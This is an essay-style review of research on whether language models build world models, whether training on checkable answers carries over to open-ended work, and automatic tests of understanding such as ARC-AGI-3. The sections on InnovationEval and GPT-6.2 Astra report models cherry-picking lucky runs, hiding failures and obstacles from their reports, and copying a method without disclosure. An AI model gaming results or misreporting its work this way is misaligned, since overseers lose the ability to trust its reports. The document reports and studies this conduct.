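More varied data has helped much more. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small models to navigate grids. The model trained on random exploration formed something like a map, while models trained on efficient routes relied on the sequence of directions. Further training on exploratory data improved the results of one of the route-trained models, but it still relied on the sequence of directions. Models may therefore need varied data early in training.

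*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) likewise attributes errors in models that generate simulated scenes mainly to gaps in the data. Collecting examples where the gaps were reduced the errors, but the experiments did not include models with billions of weights.

Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the taxi experiment with random walks, training on the data six times instead of once. An ordinary model reached a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85 percent of trips that had detours at 75 percent of turns. A model also trained to predict its own next internal state reached 0.71 and 95 percent. Predicting several turns ahead helped just as much with detours but did not improve compression.

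Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, got a larger effect from a simpler change. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 places with rules such as "right undoes left", and left out some moves whose results could be worked out from the rules and the other moves. For example, if going left from place 2 leads to place 1, then going right from place 1 must lead back to place 2. Models trained in the usual way, with every place along a path in view, got less than 1 percent of the missing moves right, and making them larger didn't help. When the intermediate places were hidden, so that models had to keep track of them, they got 96 percent right on three kinds of rule.

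The same change raised accuracy from 13 to 66 percent for models of scanned homes. It also raised accuracy from 0 to 81 percent on rules such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent" for language models with 4 to 14 billion weights that were trained further on articles that described family and other relationships. This matters for training because hiding a step takes almost no extra work and needs no human judge. But in the artificial worlds, accuracy was 95 percent for conclusions that took one step of inference and 49 percent for those that took two. In tests, smaller language models did not learn to go from "Dana's parent is Bram" to "Bram's child is Dana" with either method.

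### An experiment that could settle it

These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much model size, training data and training objective each contribute. A better experiment would vary all three in one invented city, which would be absent from any model's earlier training data. Researchers would describe millions of trips in ordinary text and train models of many sizes on them, including large reasoning models. Some models would train on efficient trips and others on wandering ones, and within each group, some would train with intermediate locations hidden.

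The researchers would then close bridges, reverse one-way streets and ask each model for new routes. They would have to use only questions whose answers follow from the trips and the stated change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that observations alone generally don't settle what-if questions, so it would be unfair to lower a model's score for missing a street that didn't appear in any trip.

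The main result is how the error rate on these questions changes as prediction loss approaches its lowest possible value for each set of trips. If errors almost disappear even for models trained on efficient trips, then good enough prediction does select for understanding, at least in a world this simple. If errors level off for those models but disappear with wandering trips or hidden locations, then understanding depends on what the model has to predict, and trainers can improve it without a human judge. If errors level off under every condition, and larger models do no better, that would be the sceptics' strongest evidence yet.

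## Whether training on checkable answers carries over to work that cannot be checked

Much of the recent progress in AI mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem. No verifier can mark an essay on the causes of the First World War or a plan for a research project. RLVR could improve a model's work on these only through transfer, which means getting better at kinds of task that the training left out.

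How much RLVR carries over depends partly on what it does to a model. If it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, there is less to carry over than if it adds new abilities. If it rewards right answers regardless of how the model reached them, the model may just get better at guessing.

### New abilities or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models that had been through RLVR with the "base" models they started from. Most tests give a model one attempt at each problem. Yue and colleagues allowed many, sometimes hundreds, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

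1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how this can happen.

| Model | Chance per attempt, A | Chance per attempt, B | Average solved, 1 attempt | Average solved, 200 attempts |
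|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on problem A, but it can no longer solve problem B. Problems like B can easily contribute little to RLVR training. If the model makes eight attempts at a time and each has a 2 percent chance of success, only about 15 percent of groups will contain a solution. In the other groups every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from the problem, while training on other problems keeps changing how it responds.

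Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR methods of the time mostly helped models find solutions that their base models could already produce. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what it could solve.

One reply is that allowing many attempts overstates the base model's ability, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. A program that guesses at random among five possible remainders has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this, and found sound reasoning behind at least one correct answer for most of the hard problems they checked by hand. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applied a stricter test on recent competition problems, counting an attempt only if the answer was correct and an AI judge accepted the reasoning.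 On this test, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts.

Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model failed however many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where the base model had been weakest. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to come from particular training runs rather than from RLVR in general.

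The distinction between making an existing ability more reliable and adding a new one also matters less than it seems to for long pieces of work. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete about one argument in 23,000. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9 percent, it will complete 37 percent of them. In practice, the trained model can do something the base model can't, even though the base model could manage every step.

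### Right answers from bad reasoning

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested whether models rewarded for correct final answers could also write sound proofs. They gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. They did this soon after the contest, before the solutions could enter any training data. Expert markers graded the attempts as they would a contestant's.

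Almost every model scored below 5 percent, although the same models did very well on competitions that require only a numerical answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added shortly afterwards, scored about 25 percent. The models skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, and assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold. Some put a final answer in a box when the problem didn't require one, which the researchers traced to training on answers. The models consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

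This was strong evidence that rewarding answers had not taught those models to prove things, but it went out of date in about four months. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Neither company published enough about its methods to show how much of the improvement came from rewarding final answers and how much from rewarding good proofs.

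AI has since gone far beyond competition problems. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a proof had been announced of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture Schaul had used in his hypothetical example of a closed system. The proof, made with Claude, is written in Lean, whose checker verifies every step. In the same month, OpenAI released an AI proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

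*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) took the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most often and found that 32 had been resolved in six months, during the wave of AI results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not succeeding mainly by searching for counterexamples, which needs less insight than a proof.

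A sound proof checker rejects invalid arguments, so the complaint that models reach right answers through bad reasoning does not apply to formal proofs. The results also make it hard to argue that AI only recombines solutions it has seen, because nobody had solved these problems before, and the matrix result contradicted what many experts believed. Proving such theorems shows a good deal of understanding by the behavioural definition, since it requires handling unfamiliar cases and seeing what follows from what. Explaining the proof to a mathematician is a separate skill, which a proof checker doesn't reward.

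The proofs are weak evidence of transfer, though. Mathematics is the subject where a verifier is most useful, so even people who expect AI to improve only where it has verifiers would have predicted success there first.

### Research that takes judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on a largely software-based set of tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

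METR also set tasks that call for judgement, including designing new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. But METR now rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated models' designs "clearly below the bar".

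A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. The size of that improvement cannot be compared with going from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, because the two scales have no common unit. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, a more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. In this test, a model must carry out a whole research project, from having an idea to running the experiments and writing up the results. The researchers chose a recent paper that introduced SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method.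 Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

Fable 5's method produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent once the researchers accounted for this. Sol seems to have copied methods it already had access to.

Both models still wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, so that luck would make a useless method look good. Their recorded reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned these runs only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own.

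InnovationEval is a less clear test of unverifiable work than it appears, because a program could score each method the models tried. However, this program was expensive to run, and its scores did not show which idea to try next. The models' difficulties also went beyond finding good ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the original result even though they had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments.

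OpenAI has published figures on its staff's use of AI in *Research acceleration*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks related to inference (running finished models). The programming failures don't fit a simple split between checkable and uncheckable work, because programming is one of the subjects where verifiers are most common. Real programming at an AI company may depend on unwritten requirements and on how a large system fits together, which practice tasks with neat tests leave out.

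### One curve or two

The philosopher Toby Ord claims that skills without a verifier follow a lower curve than skills with one. This could mean that unverifiable skills started improving later but are improving just as fast, or that they are improving more slowly.

The ratio between the time horizons for checkable work and for judgement can help show whether judgement is following the same curve late or improving more slowly. If the horizon for checkable work doubles every 3.6 months and judgement follows a year behind, the ratio will stay at about ten, but if judgement is on a slower curve, the ratio will keep growing.

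Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, using tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If benchmark tasks and real work followed the same curve, with task length doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be about 18 months behind.

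Naam also reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which favours a slower curve. But the evidence covers only a few months, and one side of the comparison is extrapolated from other scores. A company's internal tasks also differ from benchmark tasks in many ways besides being harder to check.

Evidence from Anthropic is more encouraging for transfer. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. A speed-up that large might mean that models are getting better at judging what to try, which research requires. It might also mean that they write code and run experiments much faster while people still choose the direction.

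Progress on hard-to-check work may be steadier than it appears. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment in which 12 models released over three years were each given the same task of reproducing a piece of research. Judged only on whether the result was usable, the models failed repeatedly and then suddenly succeeded, but a finer scale showed gradual improvement years earlier. The first models' attempts were so far off that a checking program would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. Some tasks that people now call unverifiable may look that way for the same reason, though it is hard to see what sort of program could ever check an essay on the First World War.

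Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, but still expect capabilities to improve quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). Beren Millidge, an AI researcher at the company Zyphra, takes the possibility of a lasting gap seriously but thinks it unlikely. He said that if AI had not transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical reason would be that models had become extremely good at whatever people benchmark without generalising beyond it (Patel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He added that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

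Even if models' judgement were improving as fast as their mathematics, RLVR might not be the cause. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* considers the possibility that companies may be working hard on many domains separately, with no transfer between them. A model that wrote better essays after a year of training on mathematics might have improved because its developer also paid for good essays to train it on.

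### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, collected its scores and early reactions in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra matched the best rival, Fable 5.2, on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It took a clear lead, mainly in science-heavy fields, on a set of professional tasks called GDPx. It scored 41 percent on a robotics benchmark, about double the previous record.

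User feedback was mostly negative. Mowshowitz sums up Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but having great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that is what the user meant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model's intelligence extraordinary but said the company had more to do to make its models nice to work with.

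GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions from its own reports are more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section on "blocker deception", and its overview says that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, an explainer on the website Pickuma, cites a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. The comparison is presumably with GPT-6 Astra. A doubling could be a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent or from 20 percent to 40 percent, and the second would matter much more to anyone relying on the model.

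One would expect a model to hide failures if its training rewarded work for looking finished to a checker. Hiding failures also resembles the behaviour of the models in InnovationEval. But the tests measured how often Astra hides failures, not why, and OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models.

Astra's record on judgement is also mixed. Its alignment score on GDPx was 37.6 percent, about four times the previous best. Much of that gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and kept personal data private. It set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark of taste in choosing experiments, though Mowshowitz warns that the benchmark may measure something narrower and that the answers may have leaked. It did worse than chance on TASTE, a different test with a similar name.

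Astra is good evidence that a model can reach top scores on checkable tasks without becoming equally good at understanding what people ask of it. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that training on checkable tasks always carries over, so transfer, if it happens, is neither automatic nor complete. Whether RLVR caused Astra's faults, or whether a model with the same scores would have to share them, can't be established without a second Astra trained differently.

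The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned about a related mistake when OpenAI was testing the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he says that inferring general intelligence from particular feats is the fallacy of composition. The same caution applies to particular failures, since a model that misreads instructions may still understand number theory very well.

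### Learning taste from noisy feedback

People acquire judgement without a verifier, although the discussion so far assumes that judgement lags for lack of one. A novelist hears from an editor and a few reviewers who disagree with one another, and a scientist may wait ten years to find out whether a project was worth doing, yet many novelists and scientists develop excellent taste.

One argument is that missing verifiers are not the real obstacle, because learners gradually develop their own sense of what is good and use it to judge unfinished work that nobody else has seen. Outside feedback only has to keep that sense roughly accurate, so it can be rare and often wrong. On this view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works so well in mathematics partly because models learn to check their own work as they go, for instance by trying a conjecture on an example or checking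 whether a step follows.

The harder problem is then exploration, or how a learner finds things worth trying. A chess program can search through moves, but the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. Strong human players get round this by thinking in concepts such as king safety, which apply to many positions. But players learn whether a new concept is useful only in hindsight, perhaps many games later. The same is true of scientists trying a new approach to a problem.

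Another part of the argument is that learners improve at the things they are responsible for. A child who chooses a question, designs an experiment and sees it fail learns something about which questions are worth asking, while a child who carries out somebody else's design learns to carry out designs. Held and Hein raised kittens in pairs, with one kitten walking around while the other rode in a small gondola and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. A language model learning to predict text is like the kitten in the gondola, because it has no influence over what it reads next. In RLVR the model writes its own attempts, but trainers usually choose the problems.

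If this is right, premise 4 is less of a barrier than it seems. A model might need only a modest number of fallible human judgements if it chose its own projects and finished them. This would also be a good reason to give models larger, messier tasks.

The argument is plausible about the value of choosing one's own work, but it makes noisy feedback sound safer than it is. Errors average out only if they are random, and the judges' errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment were not. An editor also gives a novelist much more than a score, because she can explain what is wrong with a chapter and clarify her comments when asked. The kittens were learning to move, which is very different from learning which scientific questions matter.

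Current models also check their own work badly outside mathematics. John Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, told Patel that progress is repeatedly held up where models have worse judgement than people or can't check themselves well enough. InnovationEval gave its models control of a project from start to finish, and they used some of that freedom to collect lucky results. But it tested the models without training them, so it doesn't show what models would learn from many such projects if they were marked honestly.

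### How to find out

Comparing released models can't show much about the effect of RLVR, because companies change many things at once and publish little about them. A controlled experiment would start with several copies of one base model and give them all the same basic training in following instructions. Some copies would then get no RLVR, and others would get increasing amounts of it, using only mathematics and programming.

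Experts would then set the copies work that no program can mark, such as explaining a surprising experimental result to a student, finding the weak point in a historian's argument, or proposing a research project. The experts would not know which copy had produced which answer. They would have time to ask follow-up questions and would grade on a fine scale, because pass-or-fail grading could miss steady progress. Because experts can share a mistaken assumption, the researchers would also carry out a random sample of the proposed projects to see which worked.

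If the experts' grades rose with the amount of RLVR, the training would have transferred to judgement, and the rate of increase would show how much judgement improves for a given gain in mathematics. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the gap between judgement and mathematics was closing. If the grades stayed flat while the mathematics scores rose, the improvement METR saw in test design must have come from something other than transfer, and trainers would have to reward judgement directly.

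Another set of copies could test the argument about taste. Half would choose their own research projects and half would work on assigned ones, and both halves would receive the same small number of expert comments. If the copies that chose for themselves later proposed much better projects, models may need freedom to explore more than they need a verifier. If both halves mainly learned to please the commenters, more freedom would not help until the comments improved.

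## Tests of comprehension that need no human marker

Training needs far more scores than human experts can supply, so researchers have looked for signs of understanding that a program can measure. Examples include whether a student model learns from an explanation and how few moves a system needs to win a game it has never seen. Researchers have used most of these measures only as tests, but they have used a few as the reward in training.

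### Four signs of understanding

Bieger and Thórisson's *Evaluating Understanding* (2017) treats understanding something as having an accurate internal model of how its parts affect one another. It offers a useful checklist of what a system with such a model should be able to do: predict the thing's behaviour, achieve goals with it, explain it and recreate it.

The running example is an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with built-in delays. A prediction question can run forwards, from inputs to outputs, or backwards. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an AI system that learns the output was 1 should be able to work out the inputs. A goal might be to make one of the circuit's outputs 1 within ten time steps, while controlling only two of the three inputs and keeping a certain wire at 0. If that output copies another wire after a three-step delay, the system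 has to get that wire to 1 three steps before the output needs to be 1. To recreate the circuit, the system has to give a complete model of it.

Bieger and Thórisson consider prediction alone the least thorough test, because a system can often predict from correlations without knowing what causes what. They also recommend asking many small questions instead of one that covers everything, because failing the large one wouldn't show which part the system had misunderstood.

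If a computer can simulate the circuit, it can mark three of the four signs cheaply. It can compare predictions with the simulation, check whether the system reached its goal, and run the system's copy of the circuit alongside the original. The fourth sign is an explanation, and the computer has nothing to compare it with. One workaround is to give the explanation to another model and measure what that model can then do.

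### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should let a reader predict how the explainer would answer a slightly different question. Suppose a model answers that a stone will reach the ground before a feather, and explains why. A program then alters the question, for example by putting both objects in a vacuum or gluing the feather to the stone. A reader, which can be another model, uses the explanation to predict the first model's answers to the altered questions. Researchers call an explanation "simulatable" if it makes these predictions accurate.

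The reader could guess many of the answers anyway, so the score has to subtract a baseline:

score = share predicted with the explanation − share predicted without it

If a reader correctly predicts the model's answers to nine of ten altered questions with the explanation and six without it, the explanation scores 0.3. This test takes ten answers from the model and twenty predictions from the reader, which together cost far less than five minutes of an expert's time.

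Researchers devised this as a test of whether explanations match what a model does. Its flaw as a training reward is that it would favour being predictable over being right. A model that explains that heavy things always fall faster, and answers every question by that rule, would get an excellent score. So would a model that packed its explanation with answers to the most likely variations of the question. A trainer could also require the answers to be correct, but would then need a source of correct answers. A simulation could provide them for falling objects, but not for the causes of a war.

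### Teaching a student model

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did train on the effect of explanations. They work at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their teacher model receives a problem together with its solution, and has to write an explanation that connects the two. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and a program measures how much probability the student gives to the known solution. The reward is

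reward = *S* − 3*K*

*S* is the average log probability that the student gives to the words of the solution. *K* is the average distance (KL divergence) between the student's and the teacher's predictions of each word of the explanation. For these predictions, the teacher's input includes the solution, while the student's contains only the problem and the explanation so far. Each term also includes a hundredth of its value at the worst single word, so that averaging over a long explanation doesn't hide one impossible step.

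*K* is needed because, with *S* alone, the best explanation would simply repeat the solution. Suppose the problem is to factorise 30,031 and the explanation begins "59". The teacher gave this word a probability of one, but a student that has seen only the problem might give it one in a thousand, so the word adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to *K*. An explanation that tries the small primes in turn keeps *K* low because the student might have taken the same steps itself. The method is related to rewarding thoughts that improve a model's own predictions, except that here the teacher is given the answer and the student isn't.

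The student stays fixed while the teacher trains, so the reward measures how well a student can follow an explanation, not how much it learns. Cetin and colleagues measured learning afterwards by training new students on the teacher's explanations. The teacher had seven billion weights and trained for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, on one machine with eight chips. For comparison, other students learned from explanations that DeepSeek-R1, a model roughly a hundred times larger, had written and another AI model had tidied up. The table gives average scores on two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions.

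| Student | Before | After DeepSeek-R1's explanations | After the small teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion weights | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The lead is modest, and on one mathematics set of only 30 problems it was a single problem for each student. Still, keeping up at all is impressive for such a small teacher. The teacher also wrote explanations for a number puzzle it had not trained on, and students trained on these explanations did better than a model trained directly on the puzzle with rewards.

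A teacher can earn this reward without understanding much. It is given the solution, and if that solution is wrong, training reinforces whatever explanation leads the student to it most smoothly, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers. When the researchers balanced the reward's terms badly, the teacher produced repetitive and overlong explanations. A stricter reward would test the student on new problems that the explanation didn't mention, but this would take more computing and still need an answer key.

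### Getting a message across

*S* rewards an explanation for making one known answer likelier. A looser version of the idea rewards a model for telling another model what it needs to know. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried this because children learn language partly from whether other people understand them. A speaker model reads a passage and summarises it. A listener model sees only the summary and a question about the passage, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. One version of the score is

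score = (1 − *λ*) × match − *λ* × (length of summary ÷ length of passage)

where the match is 1 if the listener's answer has the same wording as the correct one, and 0 if they share no words. Without the length penalty, the speaker could just copy out the passage. With *λ* at 0.5, copying earns 0 even if the listener answers perfectly, while a summary a fifth as long that leads to the same answer earns 0.4.

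The researchers took passages and questions from existing collections, so the scores needed no new human work. In response to the penalty, the speaker dropped small grammatical words, as people once did in telegrams, and became worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A penalty based on how little probability the listener assigned to the summary prevented this, but no version of the training improved the speaker's grammar.

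These were very small models, and Stöpler and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They kept the listener fixed to stop the two models from developing a private code, though they note that a speaker can still learn to exploit a fixed listener's quirks. The choice of questions matters most for understanding. A speaker can prepare a listener for factual questions by passing on names and dates, but for what-if questions it would have to convey how the events are connected. What-if questions are much harder to find in an existing collection.

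### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A model might explain a concept perfectly and still be unable to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if only someone who understands the concept could answer them all correctly.

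This holds for people, but a model may misunderstand in ways that people don't. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere. The name comes from fake villages that were said to be only façades.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. A person might misunderstand the rule or have trouble hearing rhymes, but would be very unlikely to give this combination of answers.

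To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, each model had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. People marked most of this work. The researchers doubled some of their rates, so that a rate of 1 is no better than tossing a coin, but the table shows these as ordinary percentages. Its last two rows come from automatic checks.

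| Test | Rate reported | Share wrong or contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognising its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Marking answers to its own questions | 0.62 | 31% |

The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept correctly understands it, which seems too generous to people. The pupil who could only recite ½*gt*² is a counterexample. The researchers raise a similar objection, and found that models which also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further examples. But to show that people would do better, they give examples of mistakes people wouldn't make rather than human scores on the same tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

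### Asking the same thing in different ways

The last row of the table comes from a procedure that needs no human marker:

1. A model answers a question from a standard exam, which has an answer key.
2. If it is right, it writes five more questions that depend on the same concept.
3. It writes a correct answer to each, and also a slightly wrong one.
4. In a separate conversation, the same model marks these answers. Every verdict that contradicts what it was trying to write counts against it.

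In one case, Claude 3.5 correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered that they are third cousins. This was right, because the two share great-great-grandparents, but the model marked it wrong. The procedure counts the inconsistency whether the mistake is in the answer or the marking, because a model that understood cousins would have made neither mistake.

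Mancoridis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because the procedure misses every wrong answer that the model marks as correct. That is reasonable, though an ambiguous question could also produce a contradiction and raise the rate. The two automatic checks also rank the models differently, so they can hardly both be measuring a single quality called understanding. GPT-4o often failed to recognise its own examples (0.64) but did better than average at marking answers to its own questions (0.46). o3-mini rarely failed the first check (0.03) but did worse than GPT-4o on the second (0.66).

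A consistency check compares a model's answers to questions whose answers have to fit together. Researchers have checked whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded, handle negation, and can reverse a statement they have learned. These checks require only a few extra answers from the model. They work even where experts are unsure, because nobody has to know the correct answer.

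A well-chosen check can even refute a false belief. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy things fall faster because they are heavy, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more, so it should also fall faster. A model that holds this belief will contradict itself if it is asked both how the light stone affects the heavy one's fall and whether the heavier pair falls faster. However, a person had to devise this test, and most false beliefs don't lead to such a clear contradiction.

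Rewarding consistency is also risky, because a model can be consistently wrong or can avoid contradictions by generating trivial questions. R-Zero in effect rewarded its solver for giving answers consistent with one another, and its accuracy eventually declined.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) builds on the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills than by how skilled it already is. AlphaZero, for example, plays superb chess, but it practised for 44 million games. Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, showed a system a few pairs of coloured grids and left it to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other.

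ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules, controls or goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players can rely only on very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

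The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (moves a typical successful person needed ÷ moves the system needed)²

The score is based on the square of the ratio of a person's moves to the system's, so a system that takes 100 moves where a person took ten scores 1 percent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for blind trial and error. Later levels count for more than early ones. Only actions that affect the game count as moves, so thinking does not lower the score.

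A program scores the games at almost no cost, but having a model play them is expensive. Running GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's 55 semi-private games cost about $26,000 in one set-up, or over $470 per game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Human players got about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for completing it. People also had to invent and test every game by hand.

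In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual contest.

| Model | Release | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
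| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The columns differ mostly in how much the model can remember. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. Astra got its higher scores using OpenAI's own software, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing companies, and thinks a truly general system should manage with it. But the human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the higher scores seem the fairer comparison with people.

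A good score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of understanding than most test scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's limit for random play was one success in 10,000 attempts at a level, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. These are launch-day figures, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics. Once the strongest models worked out how a game functioned, they needed about as many moves as people or fewer, although the foundation had expected AI to need far more even when it won.

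Astra also did something close to Bieger and Thórisson's test of recreation. When it could write and run code, it built small programs that modelled each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen. A trainer could score such a program by running it beside the real game with the same moves.

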